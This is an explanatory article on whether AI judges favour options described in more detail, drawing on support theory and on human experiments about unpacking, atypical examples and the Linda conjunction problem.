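# Do AI judges favor options that are described in more detail?

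## What is an AI judge, and what counts as more detail?

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to score options or choose between them. An option may be an answer to a question, a summary, a piece of code or a plan. Human judges are slow and expensive, so AI judges now do much of this work, which makes their faults matter more. An AI judge may favor an option because its description is more detailed, whether or not the option is better. People seem to do this. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people can give different probabilities to different descriptions of the same event, and that they usually judge a possibility more likely when its parts are named.

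### How an AI judge works

The judge receives a prompt, a block of text that holds instructions, the question or task, and the option or options. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write a comparison of two answers as

$$y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R_1, R_2),$$

where $I$ stands for the instructions, $Q$ for the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two answers and $y$ for the verdict. The model replies in ordinary text, and a simple program picks the verdict out of the reply. The definition that Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give is wider and also covers scores, labels and whole sentences of assessment.

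*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains an influential early prompt for AI judges. Under this prompt, the judge must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and "level of detail", explain its comparison briefly, and finish with a fixed code for a win or a tie. It must also not let the length of the answers influence its decision. The judge should therefore reward detail and disregard length, although adding detail nearly always takes more words. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still prints this prompt as its example of AI judging.

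In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two options and picks one or declares a tie. In single scoring, it sees one option at a time and gives it a number, such as 1 to 10. Single scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many options, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options. But its scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored answers separately on a scale from 0 to 100, and 59.8 percent of 7,000 pairs tied. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it almost always preferred one. A small effect of presentation can therefore leave a coarse score unchanged and still decide a pairwise comparison.

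The person who writes the prompt decides whether the judge may declare a tie. Gu and colleagues describe versions with two possible verdicts (one option or the other), with three (a tie as well), and with four, where the judge separates a tie between good answers from a tie between bad ones. If ties aren't allowed, a judge that finds no difference in quality must choose on some other basis, often the order of the options. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it preferred the one shown first, saying it was "more detailed". After they swapped the order, GPT-4 preferred the other answer and gave the same reason. A judge's statement that it chose an answer for its detail is therefore weak evidence that detail influenced the choice.

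The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the options in both orders, and to record a tie unless the same option wins both times. This precaution is still necessary. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave four judges pairs of summaries of nearly equal length and allowed no ties. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Letting the judges answer "equal" and having them reflect on one criterion at a time cut the disagreement between orders by 44 to 65 percent.

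The win rate of an option or a model is the share of its comparisons that it wins, regardless of the reason. Some researchers leave out ties, while *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side, so six wins, two ties and two losses make a win rate of 70 percent. To save money, evaluators often compare every model with one fixed opponent. For the 22 models and 750 test questions in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), this takes 16,500 comparisons per judge, while comparing all possible pairs would take 173,250.

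Reward models are closely related to AI judges. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that maps an input and an output to a single score. It scores one answer at a time, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes, and the answer with the higher score counts as preferred. Developers use judges and reward models to rank and train language models, because their verdicts can replace costly human preferences. Judges also choose among plans. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that propose several ways to restructure code, and found that selecting the best proposal before coding starts can bring the result closer to what human developers chose.

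### Five kinds of detail

Suppose a hospital is considering two plans to shorten its waiting times. The first is to send patients appointment reminders, since missed appointments lengthen the wait for everybody else. Patients miss 6.5 to 30 percent of appointments, according to *Effectiveness of Personalised Phone Calls and Short Message Service Reminders*. The second plan is to hold joint clinics, where a patient sees several specialists in one visit. An AI judge has to say which plan will shorten waits more. The description of the reminders gets longer, while the description of the joint clinics stays the same.

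| Kind of detail | The reminder plan as the judge reads it |
|---|---|
| None (a packed description) | "The hospital will send patients reminders." |
| Unpacking | "The hospital will send patients reminders by post, telephone, text message or some other means." |
| Narrowing detail | "The hospital will send patients reminders by text message, two days ahead, at nine in the morning." |
| Rationale | "The hospital will send patients reminders. People who forget leave slots empty, and people who remember in time can cancel, so that somebody else gets the slot." |
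| New relevant information | "The hospital will send patients reminders. In a review of 26 studies, reminded patients were 23 percent more likely to attend." |
| Elaboration without content | "The hospital will send patients reminders, as part of a comprehensive approach that reflects the importance of timely communication." |

Unpacking a possibility means naming its components without changing what it covers. Without the words "or some other means", the list would leave out, say, a message in an app. Since the plan is the same, a careful judge should return the same verdict. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) points out that unpacking can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, so a judge that had forgotten about telephone calls may well reach a better verdict after reading the list. In that case the first verdict was careless, and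 a judge that had considered every means from the start would have no reason to change its verdict.

Narrowing detail joins conditions with "and" where unpacking joins cases with "or". Every added condition rules something out. If the question is how probable it is that the hospital will do all this, the answer can only stay the same or fall:

$$P(\text{reminders and texts and two days ahead}) \le P(\text{reminders}).$$

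A judge that finds the longer story more probable has made a logical error, but which plan would work better is a different question. The value of the vague plan is an average over the ways the hospital might carry it out, weighted by their probability. If the judge has grounds to think that text messages two days ahead would work better or worse than that average, its verdict may properly change in either direction. Strictly speaking, it is now judging a different option. The two questions are easy to confuse because the chance that waits fall *if* the hospital sends texts can exceed the chance that they fall *if* it sends some unspecified kind of reminder.

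A rationale is an argument for or against an option, shown next to it. Adding one changes the judge's view of the reasons but not the plan itself. The verdict should change if the argument is sound and the judge had missed it, but not if the judge could have worked it out alone or the argument is merely fluent. Nobody has argued for the joint clinics, and a careful judge would not take that as evidence that no good argument for them exists.

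Experiments suggest that many judges are less careful than this. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a candidate answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7 percent with a plain one. They also rejected fewer of the correct answers and showed no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong, so the explanations mostly made them more willing to accept answers. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more of the wrong answers when there was an explanation. Generic text in the form of an explanation, with nothing about the specific case, did not make the judges more accepting, so extra words alone cannot account for the effect.

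New relevant information is a fact that bears on the question and that the judge did not have. It should change verdicts, though how much depends on what the fact is worth. The 23 percent figure comes from *Efficient patient care in the digital age*, which also cites a study of ten American clinics where telephone reminders lowered the rate of missed appointments only from 16.3 to 15.8 percent. An advocate of reminders would quote the first result and leave out the second. For the rival plan, *Countdown to lobectomy* reports that a joint clinic for lung cancer patients may have cut waits for surgery by as much as 27 percent. This does not show that joint clinics work better than reminders, because the 27 percent concerns waiting time and the 23 percent concerns attendance. The hospital in the lung cancer study also began to pool its patients at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of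 the gain came from the clinic.

The last kind, content-free elaboration, is wording that sounds substantive but gives no relevant information. Padding is similar but plainly redundant or off the point, as in "These reminders will remind patients of the appointments that they have." Neither should affect a verdict on the plans, though padding deserves a lower mark when the judge is assessing the writing. The two need separate names because a judge can respond to them in opposite ways. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content. It chose the one with authoritative-sounding elaboration every time, but marked down obvious filler. The strongest judges in the study showed no preference for elaboration.

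### Holding the option fixed

The question has two parts. The first is whether the judge's verdict changes when we replace a short description of one option with a fuller one and leave the rival's description unchanged. An experiment can settle this. The second is whether the added wording gives the judge a reason to change its verdict. That depends on which kind of detail was added, and we can't answer it from a win rate.

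Ye and colleagues built their tests on the first half. They have a language model rewrite one of the two answers, for instance by making it longer or adding an invented citation, and then compare the judge's verdict before the rewriting, $y$, with its verdict after, $\hat{y} = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R_1, g(R_2))$, where $g$ is the rewriting. If the rewriting has preserved the meaning, any difference between $y$ and $\hat{y}$ is a fault in the judge. But a model that lengthens an answer can easily add a new fact or distort an existing one. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students in computer science therefore checked a sample of 250 lengthened answers for changes in the facts and the reasoning, with three students checking each one.

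When two answers have the same content, the judge should call a tie. But wording that is irrelevant in one task can be evidence in another, as Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) show with source labels and citation marks in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. In one set of answer pairs that differed only in such marks, GPT-5.5 chose the answer that had them 85.8 percent of the time, when it should have called a tie. Yet if the task is to produce an answer that a reader can trace to its sources, the marks are part of what the judge has to assess. Strict instructions to ignore them led to the opposite error, where judges called ties between answers when one really was better supported.

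Support theory concerns unpacking, where a more detailed description covers exactly what the short one did. Most experiments on AI judges instead vary how much relevant information or empty wording an answer contains, and a longer answer often has more of both. These experiments have produced a good deal of evidence on verbosity bias, a preference for the longer answer beyond what its quality warrants, but that evidence doesn't show whether an AI judge would rate "reminders by post, telephone, text message or some other means" above plain "reminders".

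## What does support theory say about detailed descriptions?

Support theory predicts that people who read "reminders by post, telephone, text message or some other means" will judge the hospital at least as likely to adopt the plan as people who read only "reminders". Standard probability theory assigns probabilities to events, so both groups should give the same answer. Tversky and Koehler instead assigned probabilities to descriptions of events, which they called hypotheses.

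### From support to probability

Every hypothesis $A$ has a support $s(A)$, which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, allow this impression to come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from a rule of thumb. A student may seem likely to study engineering, for example, because his personality fits the usual picture of an engineer. If exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is true, the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is $A$'s share of the total support:

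$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Suppose the hospital will adopt exactly one of its two plans, and we ask somebody how likely it is to choose reminders ($A$) rather than joint clinics ($B$). If each has a support of 3, the answer is $3/(3+3) = 0.50$. If we then list the ways the reminders could be sent, and their support rises to 4, the answer becomes $4/(4+3) \approx 0.57$, though nothing about the hospital has changed.

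The theory also limits how far a list can raise the answer. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ don't overlap and together cover exactly what $A$ covers, then

$$s(A) \le s(A_1 \lor A_2) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2),$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The left-hand inequality is the unpacking principle: a packed description has at most as much support as a list of its parts. The right-hand inequality concerns people who judge each part on its own. Their separate supports add up to at least as much as the list receives when somebody judges it as a whole. Tversky and Koehler had originally treated these last two quantities as equal. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky replaced the equality with an inequality in 1997, in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*. If the separate supports for post, telephone, text message and other means add up to 5, then no list of these four can take the probability of reminders above $5/(5+3) \approx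 0.63$. In our example, the list recovered one of the two units of support that the packed description had lost.

Describing a rival in more detail can lower an option's probability. If we leave the reminders packed and unpack the joint clinics, so that the clinics' support rises from 3 to 4, the probability of reminders falls to $3/(3+4) \approx 0.43$.

Although descriptions matter this much, the probability of $A$ rather than $B$ and the probability of $B$ rather than $A$ still sum to 1, provided that both questions use the same two descriptions. Each probability is one option's support divided by the total support for both. The probabilities can sum to more than 1 only with three or more possibilities, because a question about one of them then groups all the others as "something else". For example, if the hospital has three plans, each might have a support of 3 when named, while any two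 grouped as "some other plan" have a support of only 4. Each plan then gets a probability of $3/(3+4) \approx 0.43$, and the three probabilities sum to about 1.29.

### Separate parts and whole lists

Tversky and Koehler asked some people how probable it is that a death in the United States has a natural cause, and the estimate was 58 percent. Others estimated the probability of each component, giving 18 percent for cancer, 22 percent for heart attack and 33 percent for other natural causes. These three categories cover all natural causes, but their estimates add up to 73 percent. This is an example of subadditivity, which in support theory means judging a whole less probable than the sum of its separately judged parts.

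The 15-point gap covers both inequalities, since it runs from the packed description to the sum of separate judgments. An AI judge that reads a list of components usually gives one verdict on the whole list, so only the left-hand inequality applies. If the theory carried over to AI judges, the gap between a whole and its summed parts would be an upper limit on the effect of listing components, and the actual effect could be well below it.

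Doctors show the same gap. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short case about a 22-year-old actress with twelve hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen, whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half of the doctors divided 100 percent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent. Because the total was fixed, this left less for the other diagnoses. The share of gastroenteritis fell from 31 to 16 percent, even though both groups had the same information about it and the patient.

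One experiment by Koehler and colleagues lets us examine the two inequalities separately. Stanford undergraduates read about a student who was definitely studying economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and judged how probable one of these subjects was. For 151 of them, the question packed the alternatives together, as in "economics rather than another social science". For the other 31, it named them, as in economics "rather than Political Science, Psychology, or Sociology". Averaged over six student descriptions, the probabilities of the four subjects added up to about 163 percent with packed alternatives and about 143 percent with named ones. Naming the alternatives removed roughly a third of the excess over 100 percent. The rest remained even though the question named every alternative, so a list does not receive all the support that its parts would receive separately.

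The difference is starker in *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012), a study of 32 people who plan searches for missing persons. They saw a map with a 29-square-kilometer search area where a fictional deer hunter had gone missing. Each planner first judged the probabilities that the hunter was inside and outside the area. Half of them then gave a probability to each of five segments of the area, and the other half to each of five routes by which the hunter could have left it. All of them then judged the first two probabilities again.

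| | First judgment of the whole | Sum of the five parts | Second judgment of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter inside the area (planners who judged segments) | 81% | 107% | 85% |
| Hunter outside the area (planners who judged routes out) | 19% | 72% | 22% |

The planners who went through the routes gave them a total probability nearly four times what they had just given the whole. When they judged the whole again, they raised it by only about 3 points. The two groups' judgments moved apart by a statistically significant amount, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their probability for the possibility they had unpacked, even though 25 gave the parts a higher total than the whole. The shift may have been small partly because the planners had stated a number minutes earlier and did not want to stray far from it. Most experiments on unpacking avoid this by giving each version to different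 people.

Experience did not protect the planners in Hill's sample from the unpacking effect. They had worked in search and rescue for 13.5 years on average, and 8 of the 16 with the most planning experience showed the effect, against 3 of the other 16, though chance could explain this difference. Even a few percentage points can matter in a search. Planners raise the probability that the person is outside the search area as each segment turns out to be empty, so if they start too low, they may extend the search too late.

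### Why a list adds support

Tversky and his colleagues proposed two mechanisms, memory and salience. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* illustrates the role of memory with a criminal trial, where people considering the alternatives to a guilty verdict may overlook a hung jury, one that cannot agree, until a description mentions it. Listing a possibility can also make it more salient to people who already had it in mind. The theory assumes that each component a person considers either adds support or leaves it unchanged. Without this assumption, unpacking could also lower a judgment, and Redden and Frederick (2011) found in *Unpacking Unpacking* that it sometimes does.

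The actress's case fits the memory explanation, since a doctor can easily fail to think of a kidney infection. Forgetting is a much less natural explanation for another result. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and each of them judged one of four outcomes:

- dying in hospital: 14 percent
- leaving the hospital but dying within a year: 26 percent
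- living for more than one year but less than ten: 55 percent
- surviving for more than ten years: 69 percent.

These estimates add up to 164 percent. The researchers attribute this to attention, because the four outcomes are intervals on one continuous scale and nobody needs to be reminded that a patient might live for five years. They also note that all four groups gave estimates higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Drawing a doctor's attention to one interval gives the doctor no reason to change a judgment, unlike a reminder of a forgotten disease.

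Koehler and colleagues also suggest how a packed description loses support. People seem to merge the alternatives into a single composite and judge how well the evidence fits it, rather than examining each alternative and adding up the results. In a shop burglary, for example, there might be five suspects, all employees, and evidence that the burglar had a key. Somebody who asks whether the first suspect did it compares "this employee" with "another employee", finds that the evidence fits both equally well, and may put the chance near one half. But the evidence fits each of the other four suspects too. If nothing else separates the five, "another employee" is four times as likely, and the right answer is 20 percent. Repeating the mistake for every suspect would give a total of 250 percent.

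The composite also leaves out features that only one of its members has. If only one of the alternative suspects is left-handed, "another employee" doesn't include that trait, and a clue that pointed to a left-handed burglar might have little effect on its support. Listing the suspects explicitly draws attention back to the left-handed one.

How much support a possibility loses by being packed differs from case to case. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give every component of the packed alternative a weight of its own. With four possibilities, the support for "not $A$" becomes

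$$s(\text{not } A) = w_B\, s(B) + w_C\, s(C) + w_D\, s(D),$$

where a weight below 1 means that the component counts for less than it would if somebody named it. Take an election with a popular incumbent and three challengers. People who judge the incumbent's chances may think about why the incumbent could lose, perhaps because of a business scandal, and hardly consider why any particular challenger could win. People who judge the weakest challenger are more likely to go through the stronger candidates one by one. A middling challenger would then weigh less as part of "not the incumbent" than as part of "not the weakest challenger". In four experiments, the weights did depend both on the component and on the alternative into which it was packed. No fixed bonus for packed descriptions could therefore correct the effect.

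### Is the question itself a hint?

A simpler explanation is that people overrate whatever they are asked about, perhaps because they assume that a researcher wouldn't ask about an improbable outcome. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with the same heart attack patient and 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half judged the probability that he would die during it. If people overrated the outcome in the question, the two averages should have added up to more than 100 percent. They were 78 and 21 percent, for a total of 99. With only two outcomes, both of which everyone has in mind, the surplus disappears, as the formula implies. Brenner and Koehler report the same for most experiments that set one specific possibility against another, though they also cite exceptions.

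Two further observations count against the idea of a hint. The physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes for the same patient. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated what percentage of couples have that many children. Nobody could take a digit of their own telephone number as a hint, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100 percent.

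These results make it unlikely that the question alone produces the surplus, but they don't rule out that people learn something from which components a list names. A colleague who writes "including a brain infection" presumably thought it worth mentioning, and a reader may reasonably take this into account. In most real descriptions, somebody chose what to name, so the reader of a detailed plan has more reason to look for a hint in that choice than the person with the telephone number had.

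### Evidence that fits every possibility

Koehler and colleagues changed the evidence, rather than the description, for a fixed set of possibilities. They found that evidence compatible with every possibility can raise the judged probabilities of all of them, which they called the enhancement effect. This is impossible in a consistent set of probabilities, because one can rise only if another falls.

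Their explanation builds on the weight of the packed alternative. Let $w$ be the fraction of its components' total support that "not $A$" keeps. They propose that

$$w = 1 - b\,s(A), \qquad b > 0,$$

so the stronger $A$ looks, the less carefully people examine the rest. Take four possibilities with a support of 2 each, and let $b$ be 0.1. Then $w$ is 0.8, each possibility gets $2/(2 + 0.8 \times 6) \approx 0.29$, and the total is 118 percent. If evidence triples the support of all four, $w$ falls to 0.4, each possibility gets $6/(6 + 0.4 \times 18) \approx 0.45$, and the total is 182 percent. With a constant $w$ the tripling would cancel out and nothing would change.

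In the main experiment, 115 students and staff at Stanford were told one course that a social science student had taken, and judged the probability that the student was in each of four majors. A separate group of 46 students rated how closely each course was related to each major on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Course | Average relatedness to the four majors | Sum of the four probabilities |
|---|---|---|
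| Statistics | 7.3 | 218% |
| Western civilization | 6.5 | 196% |
| French literature | 2.8 | 161% |
| Modern physics | 2.0 | 142% |

Only 7 of the 115 participants had totals of 100 percent or less. With a single fitted value of $b$, the proposed formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the average judgments, compared with 0.62 for a constant $w$. For a pair of crime stories, however, the formula's average error was slightly larger than that of a constant $w$.

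When other students estimated what percentage of the social science students in a course had each major, instead of the probability for one named person, the totals were closer to 100 percent. They fell from 187 to 161 percent for statistics and from 157 to 111 percent for French literature. To check whether people had confused the probability of a major given the course with the probability of the course given the major, the researchers asked another 35 students for the second quantity. Their answers differed systematically from those to the original question, so confusion can't be the whole explanation.

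The crime stories are closer to what happens when a description gets longer. Participants judged how likely each suspect in an embezzlement and a murder was to be guilty, read more about the case, and judged again. The additional material strengthened the suspects' motives and weakened some alibis. The suspects' probabilities of guilt added up to 167 percent before the new material and 194 percent after it for the embezzlement, and 143 and 181 percent for the murder. Participants raised their estimates for every suspect except one who received an alibi. Koehler and colleagues also cite an experiment by Peterson and Pitz, where people judged how many games a baseball team would win. The probabilities of three ranges of wins added up to 126 percent when people knew one statistic about the team, 161 percent with two and 186 percent with three. More statistics raised the total only when they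 pointed to different ranges, so that each range had some evidence in its favor.

So the amount of information alone is not the cause. But detail that fits an option makes that option seem more probable if the person judging doesn't check how well the detail fits the other options, even when it fits them equally well.

### From probability to evaluation

Support theory in its original form is about judging how probable something is, which AI judges seldom do. They mostly decide which option is better. Some evidence suggests that unpacking also affects decisions and evaluations.

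Redelmeier and colleagues had 148 medical students consider a journalist with a fever and a headache, who had long been taking steroids for lupus, an autoimmune disease. One version of the case ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other also named inflamed blood vessels in the brain, two further brain conditions and bleeding around the brain. Twenty percent of the students who read the short version recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 percent of those who read the long one. The medical facts were the same in both versions, but the short one wasn't neutral, because it named the one harmless diagnosis and left the dangerous ones unnamed. The result shows that it matters which possibilities a description names, but it can't separate this from the effect of naming more of them.

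*The unpacking effect in evaluative judgments* (Van Boven and Epley, 2003) provides a cleaner case. Participants read about an oil refinery whose pollution had made people in the area ill more often. Some read that it had increased "all varieties of respiratory diseases". Others read that it had increased "asthma, lung cancer, throat cancer, and all other varieties of respiratory diseases", which covers the same cases. Those who read the list thought the refinery should pay more. Each participant gave a single verdict on the whole, as an AI judge does, so the design corresponds to the left-hand inequality.

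Juries may behave similarly. JD Supra's *Account for the Unpacking Effect*, an article for trial lawyers, describes a conference paper by Polavin and Wang on car accidents and medical malpractice. Total awards were higher when the award form divided "pain and suffering" into physical pain, mental suffering, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life, but an unusual category such as humiliation kept awards lower. Like the 73 percent for natural causes, the itemized awards were sums of separate amounts, so they probably overstate the effect of a list on a single overall verdict.

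Unpacking can also raise estimates of time and money. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Kruger and Evans argued that people don't naturally break a task with many parts into enough detail. Participants who first listed the steps of formatting a document, such as adding italics and special characters, predicted that it would take longer and were less likely to underestimate the time. In studies of personal spending, people who unpacked their expected expenses predicted higher totals. The increase corrected their predictions where people normally guess too low, but made them too high where people normally guess about right.

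Harm, time and cost, like probability, are totals that seem larger as more components come to mind. The quality of a plan is not such a total. By the theory's logic, listing post, telephone and text message makes it seem more probable that the hospital will send reminders, because the reader thinks of more ways it might do so. Whether the list makes the plan seem better depends on what else it brings to mind. A reader may think of patients who get a text message in time to cancel, or of letters that arrive after the appointment.

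## When does added detail fail to raise human judgments, or lower them?

A list that makes readers think of letters arriving too late could make the reminder plan look worse. Lists can lower judged probabilities too. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes an earlier experiment in which students judged "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, so under support theory the list should have been judged at least as likely. But asthma and flu are weak examples, since they kill far fewer people than cancer or heart disease.

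### Atypical examples

To test when this happens, Hadjichristidis and colleagues had 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States judge eight events. One concerned Sarah, a happy and energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students read a packed description, which named no examples, and judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Others read a question that named either a typical example of a pet a child might hate ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Two more groups judged the packed description after spending a minute studying a list of words for a memory test. The list contained the typical examples for one group and the atypical examples for the other.

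The packed descriptions received an average probability of 56.2 percent. The other four groups gave these averages:

| Where the example appeared | Typical example | Atypical example |
|---|---|---|
| In the question | 57.3% | 44.6% |
| In the list of words to memorize | 55.1% | 55.0% |

Only an atypical example in the question made a reliable difference, lowering the average by nearly 12 points. Students who had just memorized the word "horses" presumably had horses in mind, but their judgments hardly changed. So an example has to be in the question, as part of what people are judging, and remembering it isn't enough.

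The researchers attribute this to people thinking of a category in terms of its typical members. "A natural cause" already brings cancer and heart attacks to mind, so naming cancer adds nothing new. Naming asthma makes people consider a cause they would otherwise have overlooked, and it may take the place of a stronger one. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern. Naming typical examples had no effect on people's probability judgments, while naming atypical ones lowered them. For instance, people gave death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" a lower probability than death from "a disease".

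An atypical example can also raise a judgment if it has more support than the examples it displaces. This may be why lists that include asthma have had opposite effects. The list in Van Boven and Epley's oil refinery experiment named asthma and two kinds of cancer, and it made people want the refinery to pay more. People who read only "respiratory diseases" may think of coughs and bronchitis, which are much less serious than cancer.

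Support theory can't explain why added detail would lower a judgment, because it adds up the support of the examples and no example has negative support. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the support instead. Suppose two causes of death come to mind, with supports of 6 and 5, and the description adds a third with a support of 1. The sum rises from 11 to 12, but the average falls from 5.5 to 4. The researchers propose that people add when they estimate how often something happens, and average when they judge how well examples fit a description.

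An experiment by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood supports this. After they described Linda as an outspoken and socially conscious single woman, "Linda is a journalist" received more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". The second statement can't be less probable, since it is true whenever the first one is. But Linda doesn't resemble a typical realtor, so adding that job would lower her average resemblance to the jobs listed. The reversal disappeared when people judged the probability that a randomly selected American has one of these jobs.

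Even typical examples may lower a judgment. In six studies, Redden and Frederick found that unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They argue that a longer description makes the event seem more complex, and that people treat the extra effort needed to read it as a sign that the event is improbable. If so, a list can raise a judgment by reminding people of things they hadn't thought of, but it also lowers the judgment by adding length, and a list that reminds people of nothing new only lowers it. The typical examples in the experiment with Sarah didn't lower judgments, however, so the negative effect of a few extra words can't always be large.

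The increase that support theory predicts is also less reliable than its first examples suggest. Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted three times that people would judge a list more probable than the packed description, and were right twice. One case was the criminal trial, where the list mentioned a hung jury. The other was a question about homicide, where the words "by an acquaintance or by a stranger" may have made people think of crimes of passion. Both lists probably reminded people of cases they had overlooked.

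### Judgments that add up to less than 100 percent

*A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, 1999) reported conditions under which the judged probabilities of all the possibilities add up to less than 100 percent. This is superadditivity, the reverse of the subadditivity in the estimates for natural causes of death. In one example, some people judged the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judged the probability that gasoline freezes at a lower temperature than alcohol. The two groups' average answers summed to less than 100 percent.

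Most people know little about either freezing point. Someone who finds almost no evidence for a statement may call it improbable without noticing that the alternative has just as little evidence. But weak evidence alone can't produce this result in support theory, because the theory requires the answers to two opposite questions to add up to 100 percent.

Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, therefore revised the formula to allow for people treating the possibility they are asked about differently from its alternative. Suppose the two possibilities each have a support of 2, but people credit whichever one is the alternative with 3. Each then gets $2/(2+3) = 0.40$, for a total of 80 percent. If people instead credited the alternative with only 1, the total would be about 133 percent. Their experiments found totals both above and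 below 100 percent, and the revised formula predicted people's judgments more accurately than the original.

Under the revision, the answer to a comparison between two options can depend on which option the question is about, even when both descriptions stay the same.

### Similar and varied examples

The combination of examples also matters. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked people how likely a randomly chosen Italian businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month. One version named "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", and another named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. The researchers had matched the two lists for how typical the cities were and how much support they had.

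Across 12 such events, 131 people gave an average probability of about 54 percent when the examples were varied and 49 percent when they were similar. A smaller pilot study found nearly the same gap, and its average for packed descriptions fell between its averages for varied and similar examples. A list of three examples may therefore raise or lower a judgment depending on which examples it contains, even if all are equally typical.

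The effect persists even when the question is hard to misunderstand. The researchers asked 297 people to imagine a lottery with tickets numbered from 1 to 100, and a person who had bought every ticket above 50. One group rated how likely this person was to win with "#70, #72, #74 or any other of their lottery tickets", while the other group's question listed 57, 74 and 89 instead. The ratings should have been the same, since the chance of winning is 50 percent in both cases, but they differed slightly, averaging 3.68 for the first set and 3.98 for the second on a scale from 1 to 6.

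It isn't clear why varied examples raise probability judgments. They may make people think of more of the category, or they may look more like the category as a whole. In a further experiment with 494 people, those who read varied examples then named examples from slightly more subcategories (2.99 against 2.76 on average), but this did not account for their higher probability judgments.

### Linda and narrowing detail

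Linda is best known from the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The fallacy is easy to confuse with the effect of unpacking, because a longer description can receive a higher probability in both cases. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared about discrimination and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second.

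Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" narrows the description. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable. But a packed description and a list of the cases it covers should get equal probabilities. When people give them different ones, the rules of probability don't determine which judgment is wrong, and the list may well have produced the better one.

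One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments contains both kinds of detail. Separate groups rated one of three statements on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Statement | Kind of detail | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Linda is a bank teller | None | 3.3 |
| Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is also an active feminist | Unpacking | 3.9 |
| Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement | Narrowing | 4.5 |

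The first two statements describe the same event, but merely mentioning feminism raised the rating. Asserting it raised the rating further, even though doing so ruled out some cases.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) replicated the main result by including the Linda question in a survey of 2,058 Americans. On a scale from 1 (extremely improbable) to 6 (extremely probable), one group gave an average rating of 2.43 to the probability that Linda is a bank teller, and another gave 3.38 to the probability that she is a feminist bank teller. When the same people answered again about three weeks later, the averages were 2.52 and 3.35.

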